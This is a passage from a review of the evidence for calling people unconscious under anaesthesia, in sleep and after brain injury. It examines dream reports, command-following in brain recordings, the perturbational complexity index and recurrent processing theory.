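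The largest clinical studies found that 3% to 8% of patients remembered a dream, compared with 40% to 80% of volunteers in many experiments. Sikka and colleagues attribute this gap to fragile memories, not to a difference in how often people dream. Hospital patients often receive several drugs, face many distractions as they wake and may not see an interviewer for hours. Sikka and colleagues also ran a small trial with propofol in which staff encouraged patients to dream, disturbed them as little as possible while they woke and interviewed them immediately. Of these patients, 93% remembered a dream. This figure is hard to interpret because the encouragement may have led some patients to dream who otherwise would not have, or to describe a vague impression as a dream.

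A dream report also does not show when the dream happened. The patient may have dreamed during surgery, or only in the last few minutes as the drug wore off. If all the dreams came from those last minutes, a patient who reported one could still have been unconscious for the whole operation. Sikka and colleagues regard the timing of these dreams as an open question.

Some people cannot be interviewed in time. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia with Propofol* describes volunteers who had stopped responding under one of four drugs. Of those interviewed, 15 of 18 reported disconnected experiences after dexmedetomidine, 4 of 11 after propofol and 5 of 11 after sevoflurane. But the researchers could interview only 11 of the 30 unresponsive volunteers given sevoflurane. They could not interview anyone given S-ketamine, a form of ketamine, because the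 drug was still affecting them.

### Ketamine and propofol

In one small experiment, researchers gave ketamine, propofol or xenon to groups of six volunteers, at doses that left them deeply unresponsive. All six people given ketamine reported dreams when they woke. Nobody in the other two groups did, although one person given xenon had a vague impression of something just before waking. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, which reuses some of the recordings, describes the ketamine dreams as vivid.

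People who dream under propofol usually describe simple, static scenes that are not especially strange. After ketamine, people often describe floating or flying, intense colours, distorted time and space, leaving their bodies, or death. Sikka and colleagues liken propofol dreams to NREM dreams and suggest that ketamine dreams may be closer to REM dreams, though nobody has yet compared them systematically.

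An unresponsive person on ketamine is therefore a good test for false negatives, because a theory that classifies her as unconscious is probably wrong. Propofol is more promising for finding false positives, but only with further evidence about whether the particular person is conscious. The experiment with six people per drug found no dreams after propofol, while another found them in 77% of reports.

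Measures of brain complexity tested on these volunteers were high under ketamine and low under propofol. Sikka and colleagues point out that only the ketamine group dreamed, so it is hard to tell the effects of dreaming from the effects of the drug. This makes it difficult to use the comparison to find the brain basis of experience.

### Different reports under the same drug

A better comparison is between people on the same drug who give different reports. In *Distinct EEG signatures differentiate unconsciousness and disconnection during anaesthesia and sleep*, Casey, Tanabe and colleagues (2022) repeatedly woke people during infusions of dexmedetomidine or propofol, and during natural sleep. They compared the last 20 seconds of EEG before reports of connected experience, disconnected experience and no experience. They looked for differences under dexmedetomidine first, then checked whether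 they also appeared under propofol and in sleep.

During disconnected experience, there was more slow activity towards the front and middle of the brain, and less fast activity in temporal and frontal areas, than during connected experience. When people reported no experience at all, fast activity was weaker relative to slow activity in the cingulate cortex, which runs along the inner surface of each hemisphere. This suggests that losing contact with the surroundings and losing experience involve different changes in the brain.

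The study also confirms that unresponsiveness is a poor label for unconsciousness. Sikka and colleagues put the study's rate of awareness at 44.3%, the highest of any experiment they reviewed. By contrast, people reported dreams after propofol about 16% of the time.

In 2024 Casey's group used the recordings to check ten EEG measures that others had proposed as markers of consciousness. Most of them also changed when people became disconnected, and some changed only then. A researcher who compares waking people with unresponsive ones and calls the second group unconscious may therefore mistake a marker of disconnection for a marker of consciousness. Any theory she tests against that marker will be judged on how well it predicts disconnection rather than consciousness. Casey and colleagues' design avoids this mistake, though the memory objection still applies to their "no experience" group.

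### Patients with brain injuries

Doctors have to classify patients with severe brain injuries largely by their behaviour. A patient in a *coma* does not wake up or open her eyes, whereas one in the *vegetative state* (also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome) is sometimes awake but shows no sign of awareness. A patient in the *minimally conscious state* shows signs of awareness, though often inconsistently. The diagnosis is "minimally conscious plus" if she obeys commands or speaks intelligibly, and "minimally conscious minus" if she does neither but can, for example, follow a moving object with her eyes.

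People in a vegetative state are not always unconscious. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts the best-known case, which Adrian Owen and his colleagues described in 2006. A 23-year-old woman was still in a vegetative state five months after an injury. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and walking through her home while they scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. The two tasks activated different areas, much as they do in healthy volunteers. Researchers now use the term *cognitive motor dissociation* for patients who follow commands in brain recordings but not with their bodies.

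*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 adults from six centres to find out how common this is. Each patient had a standard bedside examination and a test of command-following with fMRI, EEG or both. The bedside examiners did not know the fMRI or EEG results. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) showed command-following on fMRI, EEG or both.

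That figure comes from 241 patients, but 101 of them were minimally conscious minus, and doctors already regard such patients as conscious. *Can she hear me?* misreads it as up to one in four patients with a diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Among the other 140 patients, who were in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (20%) followed commands in a recording, which is still enough to make it unsafe to conclude from the bedside diagnosis that a patient is unconscious.

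A positive result is strong evidence of connected consciousness, because the patient has to understand an instruction, remember it and keep performing a mental task for minutes. The researchers also set strict thresholds to avoid counting random activity as a response.

A negative result shows much less. Bodien and colleagues gave the same tests to 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, and only 43 (38%) passed. Even healthy volunteers did not always pass, with rates of 70% to 100% in the studies that developed the tests. The tasks may demand more concentration than squeezing a hand, and an injured patient's alertness can change from hour to hour.

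Suppose 100 people appear unresponsive, but half of them can follow commands. If the tests detect 38% of those who can, and never give a false positive, 19 people will pass and 81 will fail, including 31 who understood the instruction. We do not know whether half is a realistic proportion, or whether the tests detect 38% of patients who cannot move, but the example shows why failing the test does not show that a patient is unconscious.

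The results also depended heavily on how and where researchers tested people. Among the unresponsive patients, 46% of those who had both fMRI and EEG passed at least one test, compared with 18% of those who had only fMRI and 13% of those who had only EEG. The proportion of patients with cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2% to 45% across sites. The sites used different tasks and recruited different patients, so 25% may not be the rate among brain-injured people in general.

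Even a perfect test of command-following would miss a patient who had lost the ability to understand speech but could still feel pain.

### Language processing in anaesthetised people

Some people show no sign of following instructions, but their brains still respond to language. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* separates these patients from those with cognitive motor dissociation, because processing a sentence is weaker evidence of consciousness than following an instruction.

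In May 2026, researchers at Baylor College of Medicine published recordings from hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus of seven patients under general anaesthesia for epilepsy surgery. The college's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* reports that these neurons could distinguish an occasional odd tone from a series of repeated ones, and improved at this over time. About 71% of the neurons responded to sound and 25% responded differently to different tones, according to *Što se događa u našem mozgu dok smo pod anestezijom?*, a Croatian news report by Dalmacija Danas.

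The researchers then played spoken stories to four of the patients. The neurons' activity differed between nouns, verbs and adjectives, and reflected predictions about words not yet spoken. The researchers caution that they studied only one type of anaesthesia and one brain region, according to HealthDay's *New Study Suggests The Brain Can Continue Learning While In An Unconscious* (2026).

Gutierrez (2026) writes in *New Study Challenges What We Know About Consciousness and the Brain* that these findings suggest understanding and predicting language may not require consciousness. That conclusion depends on the patients having been unconscious. If they were, a theory cannot treat this kind of prediction as sufficient for consciousness. If some of them were faintly aware of the story and later forgot it, the result is not evidence of what happens without experience. General anaesthesia makes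 it more likely that the patients were unconscious, but the forearm studies show why it cannot rule out forgotten awareness. The recordings are also not evidence that the patients were conscious, since neurons can respond differently to nouns and verbs without anyone experiencing the words.

The same problem arises with weaker sedation. In *Probing the (Un)Conscious Brain*, Scheinin (2022) reports that the brain's response to the meaning of words partly persisted in volunteers who had become unresponsive on dexmedetomidine. Most people in that condition later describe having had experiences, so many of these volunteers were probably conscious.

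Complex processing can also fail in people who are still conscious. Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*, note that propofol suppresses the brain's response to a break in a longer pattern of sounds, even at doses too low to put someone to sleep. We therefore can't reliably tell whether a person hears a sound from how much their brain processes it.

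### How secure each label is

The table below ranks human states by how safely a researcher could call a person in that state unconscious. The order is a judgement, especially in the middle, where the evidence comes from different kinds of study.

| State | How secure is "unconscious"? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brain death with a flat EEG | Very secure | The brain activity that theories of consciousness rely on has stopped |
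| Deep anaesthesia with propofol or xenon alone, and no experience reported on waking | Fairly secure | Reports and brain measures agree, but the drug may have erased a memory |
| NREM sleep, when the sleeper reports no experience and denies any sense of presence | Moderately secure | The sleeper may have forgotten an experience |
| Routine anaesthesia, with no response from the free hand | Moderately secure | Connected experience is less likely, but the patient may be dreaming |
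| NREM sleep, when the sleeper reports no experience | Less secure | About half of such sleepers say they had a sense of presence when asked |
| Routine anaesthesia with a muscle relaxant, and no memory afterwards | Less secure | Patients who follow commands usually forget doing so |
| Coma or vegetative state, with no response in brain recordings | Insecure | The tests miss most patients who can follow commands at the bedside |
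| Coma or vegetative state, from bedside examination alone | Insecure | One in five such patients followed commands in a recording |
| REM sleep | Very insecure | More than 80% of awakenings yield a report of experience |
| Unresponsive on dexmedetomidine | Very insecure | 15 of 18 volunteers reported experiences in one study |
| Unresponsive on ketamine | Usually wrong | All six volunteers reported dreams in one study |
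| Minimally conscious, or following commands only in brain recordings | Wrong | The patient shows evidence of awareness |

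## Perturbational complexity, a brain measure fitted to human states

A researcher can try to tell conscious people from unconscious ones without first deciding which theory of consciousness is right. She only needs a measurement that is high in one group and low in the other. One of the most successful so far is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), introduced in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013).

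Integrated information theory inspired the index. According to the theory, the parts of a conscious brain affect one another (integration) but do not all do the same thing (differentiation), so the effects of disturbing it at one point should spread widely and differ from place to place. A person can use the index without accepting the theory. Success at classifying sleepers and patients is weak evidence for any theory if the index, which assumes much less, classifies them equally well.

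### From a magnetic pulse to a number

The calculation has five steps:

1. *Pulse.* A coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse through the skull and activates a patch of cortex. This is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). The researchers repeat it 150 to 200 times or so, about two seconds apart, and the person doesn't have to do anything.
2. *Recording.* Sixty electrodes record the EEG. A computer averages the responses, which removes most activity unrelated to the pulse, and keeps roughly the first 300 milliseconds.
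3. *Table.* The computer estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signals. It then builds a table with a row for each part, or source, and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the source was significantly more active than chance would explain, given its activity before the pulse, and 0 otherwise.
4. *Compression.* The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the methods that shrink computer files, counts how many different patterns it needs to describe the table.
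5. *Normalisation.* A table with very few 1s compresses well just because it is nearly empty. The last step corrects for this, so that the score depends on how the activity is arranged and much less on how much of it there is.

The formula is

PCI = (c × log₂ L) ÷ (L × H)

where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the table, and H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), with p the fraction of entries that are 1. H equals 1 when half the entries are 1s and falls to 0 when they are all the same. A very long random table scores about 1.

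The pulse makes the method cumbersome, and *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* explores whether spontaneous brain activity could be used instead. Casali and colleagues use a pulse because spontaneous signals can look complex merely because of things like noise or muscle activity.

### Compressing three short strings

The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces. It extends each piece for as long as the piece matches a stretch that began earlier in the string, and cuts after the first digit that breaks the match. The last piece may match an earlier stretch completely, because the string can end before a digit breaks the match.

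| String | Pieces | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0 · 000000000000000 | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0110100010111001 | 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 0101 · 1100 · 1 | 7 |

In the uniform string, everything after the first 0 is a copy. The repetitive string needs one more piece to introduce the 1. In the irregular string, new patterns keep appearing. For example, its third piece starts as a copy of the earlier 1, but "10" has not occurred before, so the piece ends there.

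Half the digits in the second and third strings are 1s, so H is 1. With L = 16 and log₂ L = 4, the repetitive string scores 3 × 4 ÷ 16 = 0.75 and the irregular one 7 × 4 ÷ 16 = 1.75. The uniform string has an H of 0, so the formula would divide by zero. Researchers score any table with an H of 0.08 or less as 0, because the pulse has produced no detectable response.

Both scores are far too high because the formula is meant for long tables. If the repetitive string were 1,048,576 digits (2²⁰) long, it would still have only three pieces and score about 0.00006. A random string of that length would keep producing new pieces and score close to 1.

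A brain's response can produce a compressible table if it stays local or if many areas respond together. Casali and colleagues show both cases in one volunteer. While the volunteer was awake, the pulse set off a changing pattern across many areas, and the PCI was 0.51. In NREM sleep, the same pulse caused a brief response near the coil, and the PCI was 0.21. A stronger pulse activated much of the sleeping cortex, but the areas stayed active together for a few hundred milliseconds, and the PCI rose only to 0.23.

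### How well it sorts people

The 2013 study covered 208 recording sessions with 52 people, of whom 32 were healthy and 20 had brain injuries.

| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
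| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recently emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (awake, but able to move only the eyes) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The scores of healthy people when awake did not overlap with their scores when asleep or anaesthetised. The volunteers given propofol scored between 0.34 and 0.42 under lighter sedation, when they still reacted to a loud voice or a gentle shake. One sleeper scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

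Casali and colleagues treated NREM sleep and deep anaesthesia as clear cases of unconsciousness. They judged the anaesthetised volunteers to be unconscious from their lack of response, so the study left open whether PCI tracks consciousness or responsiveness.

Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) separated consciousness from responsiveness in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, the experiment with six volunteers per drug in which only the ketamine group described dreams. The average PCI was 0.24 under propofol, 0.17 under xenon and 0.44 under ketamine, compared with group averages of 0.47 to 0.50 when awake. The lowest score under ketamine (0.35) was above the highest under propofol or xenon (0.30).

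All 18 volunteers were equally unresponsive, so PCI can't simply be a measure of responsiveness. Sarasso and colleagues point out that ketamine and propofol both weaken a late brain response to sounds and connections from the front of the brain to the back, so those measures don't separate the two drugs. But the high PCI scores under ketamine could reflect the drug itself and not the dreams.

The benchmark study is *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016). Its 150 participants were healthy people and brain-injured people who could communicate, and each recording was classified as conscious or unconscious from their own reports. The conscious conditions included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia. A cut-off of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious recordings with 100% sensitivity and specificity.

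That figure is biased slightly upwards, because the researchers chose the cut-off to suit the same 150 people. Even with a cut-off fixed in advance, 150 correct classifications out of 150 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. Testing the cut-off on new people is fairer. Casarotto and colleagues applied it to 38 minimally conscious patients and correctly classified 36 of them (94.7%). *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on a separate group of patients in Moscow. The analysts did not know the diagnoses, and 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above 0.31.

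Related measures also provide evidence linking complexity to consciousness, and the review *Consciousness and complexity* found 182 original studies that used them. Most of the patients tested with PCI had been injured weeks or months earlier. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* reported a first trial on intensive care patients only in 2026, and it calls PCI an "emerging indicator" of consciousness. In *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), an international expert group explains that PCI is appealing because the pulse reaches the cortex directly, so the patient does not have to hear, understand or move.

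### From people who can report to people who cannot

Doctors most need the index for patients who cannot say whether they are conscious. To apply it to them, they have to reason roughly as follows:

1. Among people who can report, those who score above 0.31 describe experiences and those who score lower do not.
2. The same link holds among people who cannot report.
3. This patient cannot report and scores 0.45.
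4. So this patient is conscious.

Nobody can check the second premise directly, because that would require reports from people who cannot give them. Pradhan (2025), in *On the measurability of consciousness*, argues that any measurement has to be calibrated against an established reference, and gives the example of a speedometer, which calculates a car's speed from how fast the wheels turn and the diameter of the tyres. If someone fits larger tyres, the sensor still works but the dial shows the wrong speed. A severe brain injury could similarly change the relation between complex responses and experience.

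One possible change is that a patient has experiences even though her cortex gives only a simple response. If minimally conscious patients are conscious, this does happen, because 3 of the 50 in the two patient studies scored at or below the cut-off. A surviving island of cortex might support an experience such as pain without producing a complex response to a pulse elsewhere. The review *Indicators and criteria of consciousness* warns that a missing indicator does not rule out consciousness, especially in a brain that has reorganised after damage.

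The opposite change, a complex response without experience, is much harder to detect. Of the 43 vegetative patients in the benchmark study, 9 scored above the cut-off, 21 scored below it and 13 showed no measurable response to the pulse. In Moscow, 4 of 11 scored above it. In total, 13 of 54 patients scored high while showing no behavioural sign of awareness, and the scores can't establish whether they were conscious. If all 13 were, the index found people whom bedside examination had missed. If none were, it gave a false positive for about a quarter of vegetative patients.

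The first is at least credible, since brain recordings show that about one in five patients in a coma or vegetative state can follow commands. But these were different patients, so the similar proportions may be a coincidence. Later recovery doesn't settle the matter either. Sinitsyn and colleagues followed up three of their four high-scoring vegetative patients after six months. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. Patients can also recover consciousness that they did not have at the time of the test.

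Using each patient's highest score is sensible, because a pulse near damaged tissue may evoke very little, but it also gives an unconscious patient several chances to score as conscious. Half of the Moscow patients had only one site stimulated, so they had fewer chances than most patients in the benchmark study.

The second premise is still a reasonable working assumption, because the index gives similar results for sleep and for drugs that act in different ways, and the benchmark already included some injured brains. A high score is therefore substantial evidence that a patient is conscious, though much weaker evidence than the 100% figure suggests.

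The memory objection also applies to the calibration. If faint awareness sometimes persists in deep sleep while the cortex responds simply, the benchmark labels that state unconscious and scores PCI's false negative as correct. The calibration therefore shows only that PCI perfectly separates people who report an experience from people who report none.

### Experience or the capacity for it

All three main studies at some point describe PCI as measuring a *capacity* for consciousness or experience. This is the more accurate description, because the index measures how the cortex responds to an outside disturbance. The response shows what the cortex can do, whether or not it was doing it beforehand.

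The difference between having the capacity for experience and having an experience would not matter if everyone with the capacity were having one. This seems true of people who are awake, but less obvious for a sleeper whose dreams come and go. A single PCI score also takes about five to seven minutes of pulses, whereas studies of dreaming compare brain activity in the last 20 seconds before an awakening. A sleeper could have an experience during only part of the recording and still receive one score for all of it.

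Scores also vary among people who are certainly conscious. Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, applied a newer version of PCI to people with early Alzheimer's disease, who are awake but have trouble with attention and memory. A lower score would not show that such a person lacked experience, and calling them "less conscious" would assume that consciousness comes in levels. The benchmark does not show that someone who scores 0.60 is more conscious than someone who scores 0.45.

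### A marker and not a definition

Even if PCI never misclassified a person, it would not tell us what consciousness is. In the water example, it is more like the boiling point than like H₂O. The score depends on the number of electrodes, the length of the recording and the statistical threshold for writing a 1. Changing the software can therefore change the score without changing whether the patient is in pain. A person whose skull injury makes stimulation impossible has no PCI, but may be wide awake.

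Many things change together when people lose consciousness, so PCI's ability to sort human states does not establish the theory that consciousness consists in the combination of integration and differentiation behind the score. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that PCI falls under propofol and xenon because groups of neurons go silent after the pulse, which stops cortical areas from influencing one another. Such silences would probably also disrupt recurrent signals, higher-order representations and models of the self. Theories based on any of these would therefore also predict a low PCI in an unconscious person.

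The index also can't show whether a thermostat or a small electronic circuit is conscious. These devices have no cortex to stimulate, but someone could nudge one, record which parts switched on and off, and compress the record. The cut-off of 0.31 would be meaningless for such a short record. The irregular string above has only 16 digits and scores 1.75, well over twice the highest score of any waking person in the 2013 study. Neither that score nor a score of 0 would be good evidence about whether a device was conscious.

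A new cut-off would have to be calibrated on some circuits already known to be conscious and others known not to be. A thermostat, for example, has no waking and anaesthetised states to compare. The problem is less severe in rats, which cannot report their experiences but have a cortex, wake and sleep, and become unresponsive under the same drugs as humans. Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) applied the method to rats in *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*. Using electrodes inside the skull, they found complex responses in waking rats and far simpler ones under propofol and sevoflurane.

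## Recurrent processing as the criterion

Propofol lowers the PCI, as recurrent processing theory would predict, but several rival theories predict the same. A more direct test needs recordings that separate signals moving forward through the brain from those moving back.

### Lamme's four stages

When a picture appears, signals travel from the eyes to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain, and then to areas that respond to complex things such as shapes and faces. Victor Lamme calls this first pass the *feedforward sweep*. Processing becomes recurrent when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, or when neurons within an area influence one another through sideways connections.

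In papers from the 2000s, Lamme distinguished four stages by whether signals return and how far through the brain the processing extends:

| Stage | Processing | Example | Conscious, according to Lamme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feedforward, within sensory areas | A masked picture that the viewer ignores | No |
| 2 | Feedforward, reaching areas that control action | A masked arrow that speeds up a response | No |
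| 3 | Recurrent, within sensory areas | A visible object that the viewer ignores | Yes |
| 4 | Recurrent and widespread, including frontal and parietal areas | An object that the viewer notices and can describe | Yes, with access |

Lamme's central claim is that local recurrence (stage 3) is enough for phenomenal consciousness. Widespread recurrence adds access, so the person can reason about the object and report it. He also treats recurrence as necessary, because the feedforward sweep can categorise a face that the person does not see.

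*Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020) reviews the evidence for placing the start of consciousness between stages 2 and 3. Masking a picture leaves the brain's processing of individual lines intact but removes the signals that separate a figure from its background. When the viewer is distracted instead, the signals that combine the parts of a figure continue, even though the viewer reports seeing nothing. Lamme thinks the distracted viewer sees the figure but lacks access to it. Someone who holds that experience requires access would conclude instead that local recurrence can occur without consciousness. The argument that local recurrence is sufficient for consciousness therefore depends on the disputed distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness.

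All of this evidence comes from people who are awake and concerns the contents of consciousness. Extended to global states, the claim would be that a person is conscious whenever recurrent processing occurs somewhere in her cortex, and unconscious when it occurs nowhere in her cortex. If local recurrence is sufficient, a sleeper whose auditory cortex processes a single sound recurrently must be having an experience. Recurrent processing in an unconscious person would therefore be a counterexample to the theory, which Lamme developed mainly to explain seeing.

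### Figures and backgrounds in monkeys

A neuron in V1 responds to only a small patch of the visual scene, called its receptive field. That patch alone is not enough to determine whether a line belongs to an object or to the background. Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998), in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, used this fact to separate feedforward from recurrent activity.

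The researchers implanted electrodes in V1 of monkeys and showed them textured displays. In some displays, a figure stood out because its lines tilted differently from those in the background, and in others it stood out by its motion. They changed the figure's position but kept the pattern inside the neurons' receptive fields the same, so any change in the neurons' response had to come from information outside those fields.

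In awake monkeys, the neurons' response depended on whether the patch belonged to the figure or the background. Under anaesthesia, this difference largely disappeared, but the neurons kept their preferences for particular features inside the receptive field.

The timing in awake monkeys suggests that the missing signal was recurrent. The review *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes three steps. V1 neurons respond to the tilt of the lines about 40 milliseconds after the display appears, to the figure's boundary at about 80 milliseconds, and to the difference between figure and background at about 120 milliseconds. Removing higher visual areas abolishes only the third response, so that response probably requires signals to return from those areas.

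The experiment supports the claim that recurrence is necessary for seeing. In anaesthetised monkeys, which probably saw nothing, feedforward processing continued but a recurrent signal stopped. The experiment gives less support to a claim about global states of consciousness. Lamme (2020) assumes that anaesthesia makes every stimulus invisible, which is reasonable for a picture on a screen, but a monkey that can't see a screen might still be dreaming. Anaesthesia also changes much in the brain besides recurrence.

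A later paper, *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches*, reports weak figure-ground signals in a higher visual area called V4 in monkeys given fentanyl. This probably doesn't conflict with the 1998 experiment, which used isoflurane, a drug that causes unconsciousness. Fentanyl relieves pain without causing unconsciousness, so the later result does not show that figure-ground signals survive without consciousness.

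### Sounds in sleeping patients

*Reduced neural feedback signaling despite robust neuron and gamma auditory responses* (Hayat, Marmelshtein and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparable test in people. Thirteen patients with epilepsy had electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. During eight nights and six naps, a bedside speaker played clicks, tones, words, sentences and music while the patients were awake and asleep.

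The researchers recorded from 713 clusters of neurons, 55 of which responded to sound. They also measured two changes in the rhythms of brain activity. Fast activity (80 to 200 cycles per second) rises when someone hears a sound and probably reflects feedforward processing. Alpha and beta activity (10 to 30 cycles per second) falls, and the researchers take this fall as a likely sign of feedback. Each figure below gives the change in a response compared with wakefulness:

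| Response to sound | NREM sleep | REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Firing of neurons | −28% | −17% |
| Rise in fast activity, fine wires | −8% (could be chance) | −24% |
| Rise in fast activity, larger contacts | +27% (could be chance) | +15% |
| Fall in alpha–beta activity, fine wires | −43% | −64% |
| Fall in alpha–beta activity, larger contacts | −82% | −67% |

The sleeping brain still processed sounds in some detail. In NREM sleep, neurons in the primary auditory cortex responded nearly as strongly as in wakefulness, while responses further along the pathway were about 40% weaker. But in both NREM and REM sleep, the likely sign of feedback shrank far more than the fast activity did.

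It is uncertain whether alpha–beta activity measures feedback. In monkeys, alpha waves travel from V4 back to V1 while faster waves travel forward, and slower rhythms are strongest in the layers of cortex where feedback connections begin. These findings make the interpretation plausible, but the electrodes in the patients could not distinguish between layers. Hayat and colleagues also do not know where the feedback comes from. It might originate in frontal areas, the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) or the auditory cortex itself.

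The REM result makes it hard to treat the alpha–beta response as a marker of consciousness. People report an experience after about four in five awakenings from REM sleep, so a marker of consciousness should have recovered in that stage, but the response was roughly as weak as in NREM sleep. The REM figures come from only two to four patients, depending on the measure, and the researchers sorted recordings by sleep stage, not by what patients remembered. Still, the simplest explanation is that the response reflects connection to the surroundings, which people lose in both kinds of sleep.

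This explanation is compatible with Lamme's theory as an account of what a person is conscious of. A dreamer usually doesn't hear the sounds played to her, so the theory predicts little recurrent processing of them. It also predicts recurrent processing of whatever she is dreaming about. If she dreams of a face, signals should return to earlier visual areas and combine the face's features, although no face is present. An experiment that plays sounds cannot test the second prediction. The Hayat study therefore provides good evidence about why sleepers miss sounds but very little about whether they are conscious.

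### Frontal feedback under three anaesthetics

Anaesthesiologists have mostly studied feedback over longer distances, from the front of the brain to the parietal areas further back. Ku, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity Is a Neurophysiologic Correlate*, recorded the EEG of 18 surgical patients, nine given propofol and nine given sevoflurane.

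One of their measures was a version of *transfer entropy*, which estimates how far the past of one signal helps to predict another. For feedback from frontal to parietal areas, it is

Feedback = H(parietal now, given parietal past) − H(parietal now, given parietal and frontal past)

where H is the uncertainty that remains. Suppose the parietal signal's own past leaves 0.8 bits of uncertainty about what it will do next, and adding the frontal signal's past reduces this to 0.7. The feedback is then 0.1 bits. Swapping the two areas gives the feedforward measure.

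While the patients were awake, feedback exceeded feedforward influence. In the five minutes after they lost consciousness, feedback fell and the two became about equal. Feedback returned to its original level in the recovery room. A second method, based on the timing of the waves, also showed a drop in feedback.

Feedforward influence fell significantly when measured by transfer entropy, but not when measured by the timing of the waves. Neither method can rule out a third area that drives both signals with different delays, which would look like one area influencing the other. The result is therefore evidence that communication between these areas changes, and weaker evidence that anaesthetics selectively remove feedback.

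Ketamine provided a stronger test because it acts so differently. Propofol and sevoflurane act mainly by strengthening the brain's chief inhibitory signal, but ketamine does not, and it does not reduce fast EEG activity or the energy use of the thalamus (Mashour, 2014, *Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness*). Lee, Ku and colleagues tested whether ketamine also reduced feedback in *Disruption of Frontal-Parietal Communication by Ketamine, Propofol, and Sevoflurane* (2013). They compared 30 surgical patients given ketamine with the 18 patients from the earlier study, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Common brain processes of anesthetic induced unconsciousness identified* (2013). Frontal feedback fell under ketamine too, while feedforward influence persisted.

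Mashour, a co-author of both studies, proposes that loss of feedback is a common cause of unconsciousness under all three drugs. (He declares a pending patent on using such measures to assess consciousness.) But people who are unresponsive on ketamine usually turn out to have been dreaming. A criterion that requires frontal feedback would wrongly class these dreamers as unconscious, a false negative. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a review, therefore treats the measure as an index of connected consciousness. This agrees with the REM result, since dreamers on ketamine and in REM sleep have both lost contact with their surroundings.

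The choice of measure also matters. *Electroencephalographic effects of ketamine on power, cross-frequency coupling, and connectivity* found that ketamine reduced frontal-to-parietal influence in the alpha rhythm but did not change one measure of how closely the two areas' signals matched. *Windows to Consciousness*, a review of studies from 2014 to 2024, starts from the view that the evidence for a shared effect of these drugs is unclear.

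Lamme requires only stage 3, so researchers would have to measure feedback within sensory cortex to test his criterion. Even a perfect measure of frontal feedback, which belongs to stage 4, would not test it. Dreams under ketamine are a problem for a theory that requires frontal feedback, but Lamme can say that the dreamer's sensory areas are still processing recurrently. The review *fMRI in Non-human Primate* cites a study that measured feedback within sensory cortex under propofol and found weaker connections in both directions between two auditory areas. Lamme's theory predicts that ketamine spares such connections, at least for the contents of the dream.

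Evidence that feedback declines would also not favour Lamme over his rivals, because most major theories of consciousness require some kind of feedback, as Sikkens, Bosman and Olcese (2019) point out in *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States*. Lamme's distinctive claim is that local recurrence is sufficient, and the way to test it is to look for recurrence in unconscious people.

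### Recurrence in brains that seem unconscious

The slow waves of deep sleep are the most familiar example of recurrent activity in an unconscious state. Neurons in the cortex excite one another in loops, which keeps them firing together for a few hundred milliseconds. The activity then dies down, and the neurons stay silent until a few of them fire and start the cycle again. In 2000 Maria Sanchez-Vives and David McCormick showed that slices of ferret cortex produce this rhythm in a dish, so it needs no input from the rest of the brain.

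Posterior slow waves are stronger before sleepers report no experience than before they report a dream. This suggests that recurrent excitation is not enough for consciousness, since if it were, a person in deep sleep would have an experience during each slow wave. Some of these sleepers may have forgotten an experience, but if recurrence were enough, it would be strange for one of its most conspicuous forms to mostly precede reports of no experience.

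Lamme could object that slow waves do not carry information about anything in particular. That objection is harder to make about responses to unexpected sounds. When a person hears four identical tones followed by a different one, the brain responds strongly to the odd tone, and this response partly survives sleep and anaesthesia. If the same five-tone pattern repeats many times, five identical tones become unexpected. The brain's response to this break in the repeated pattern disappears in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

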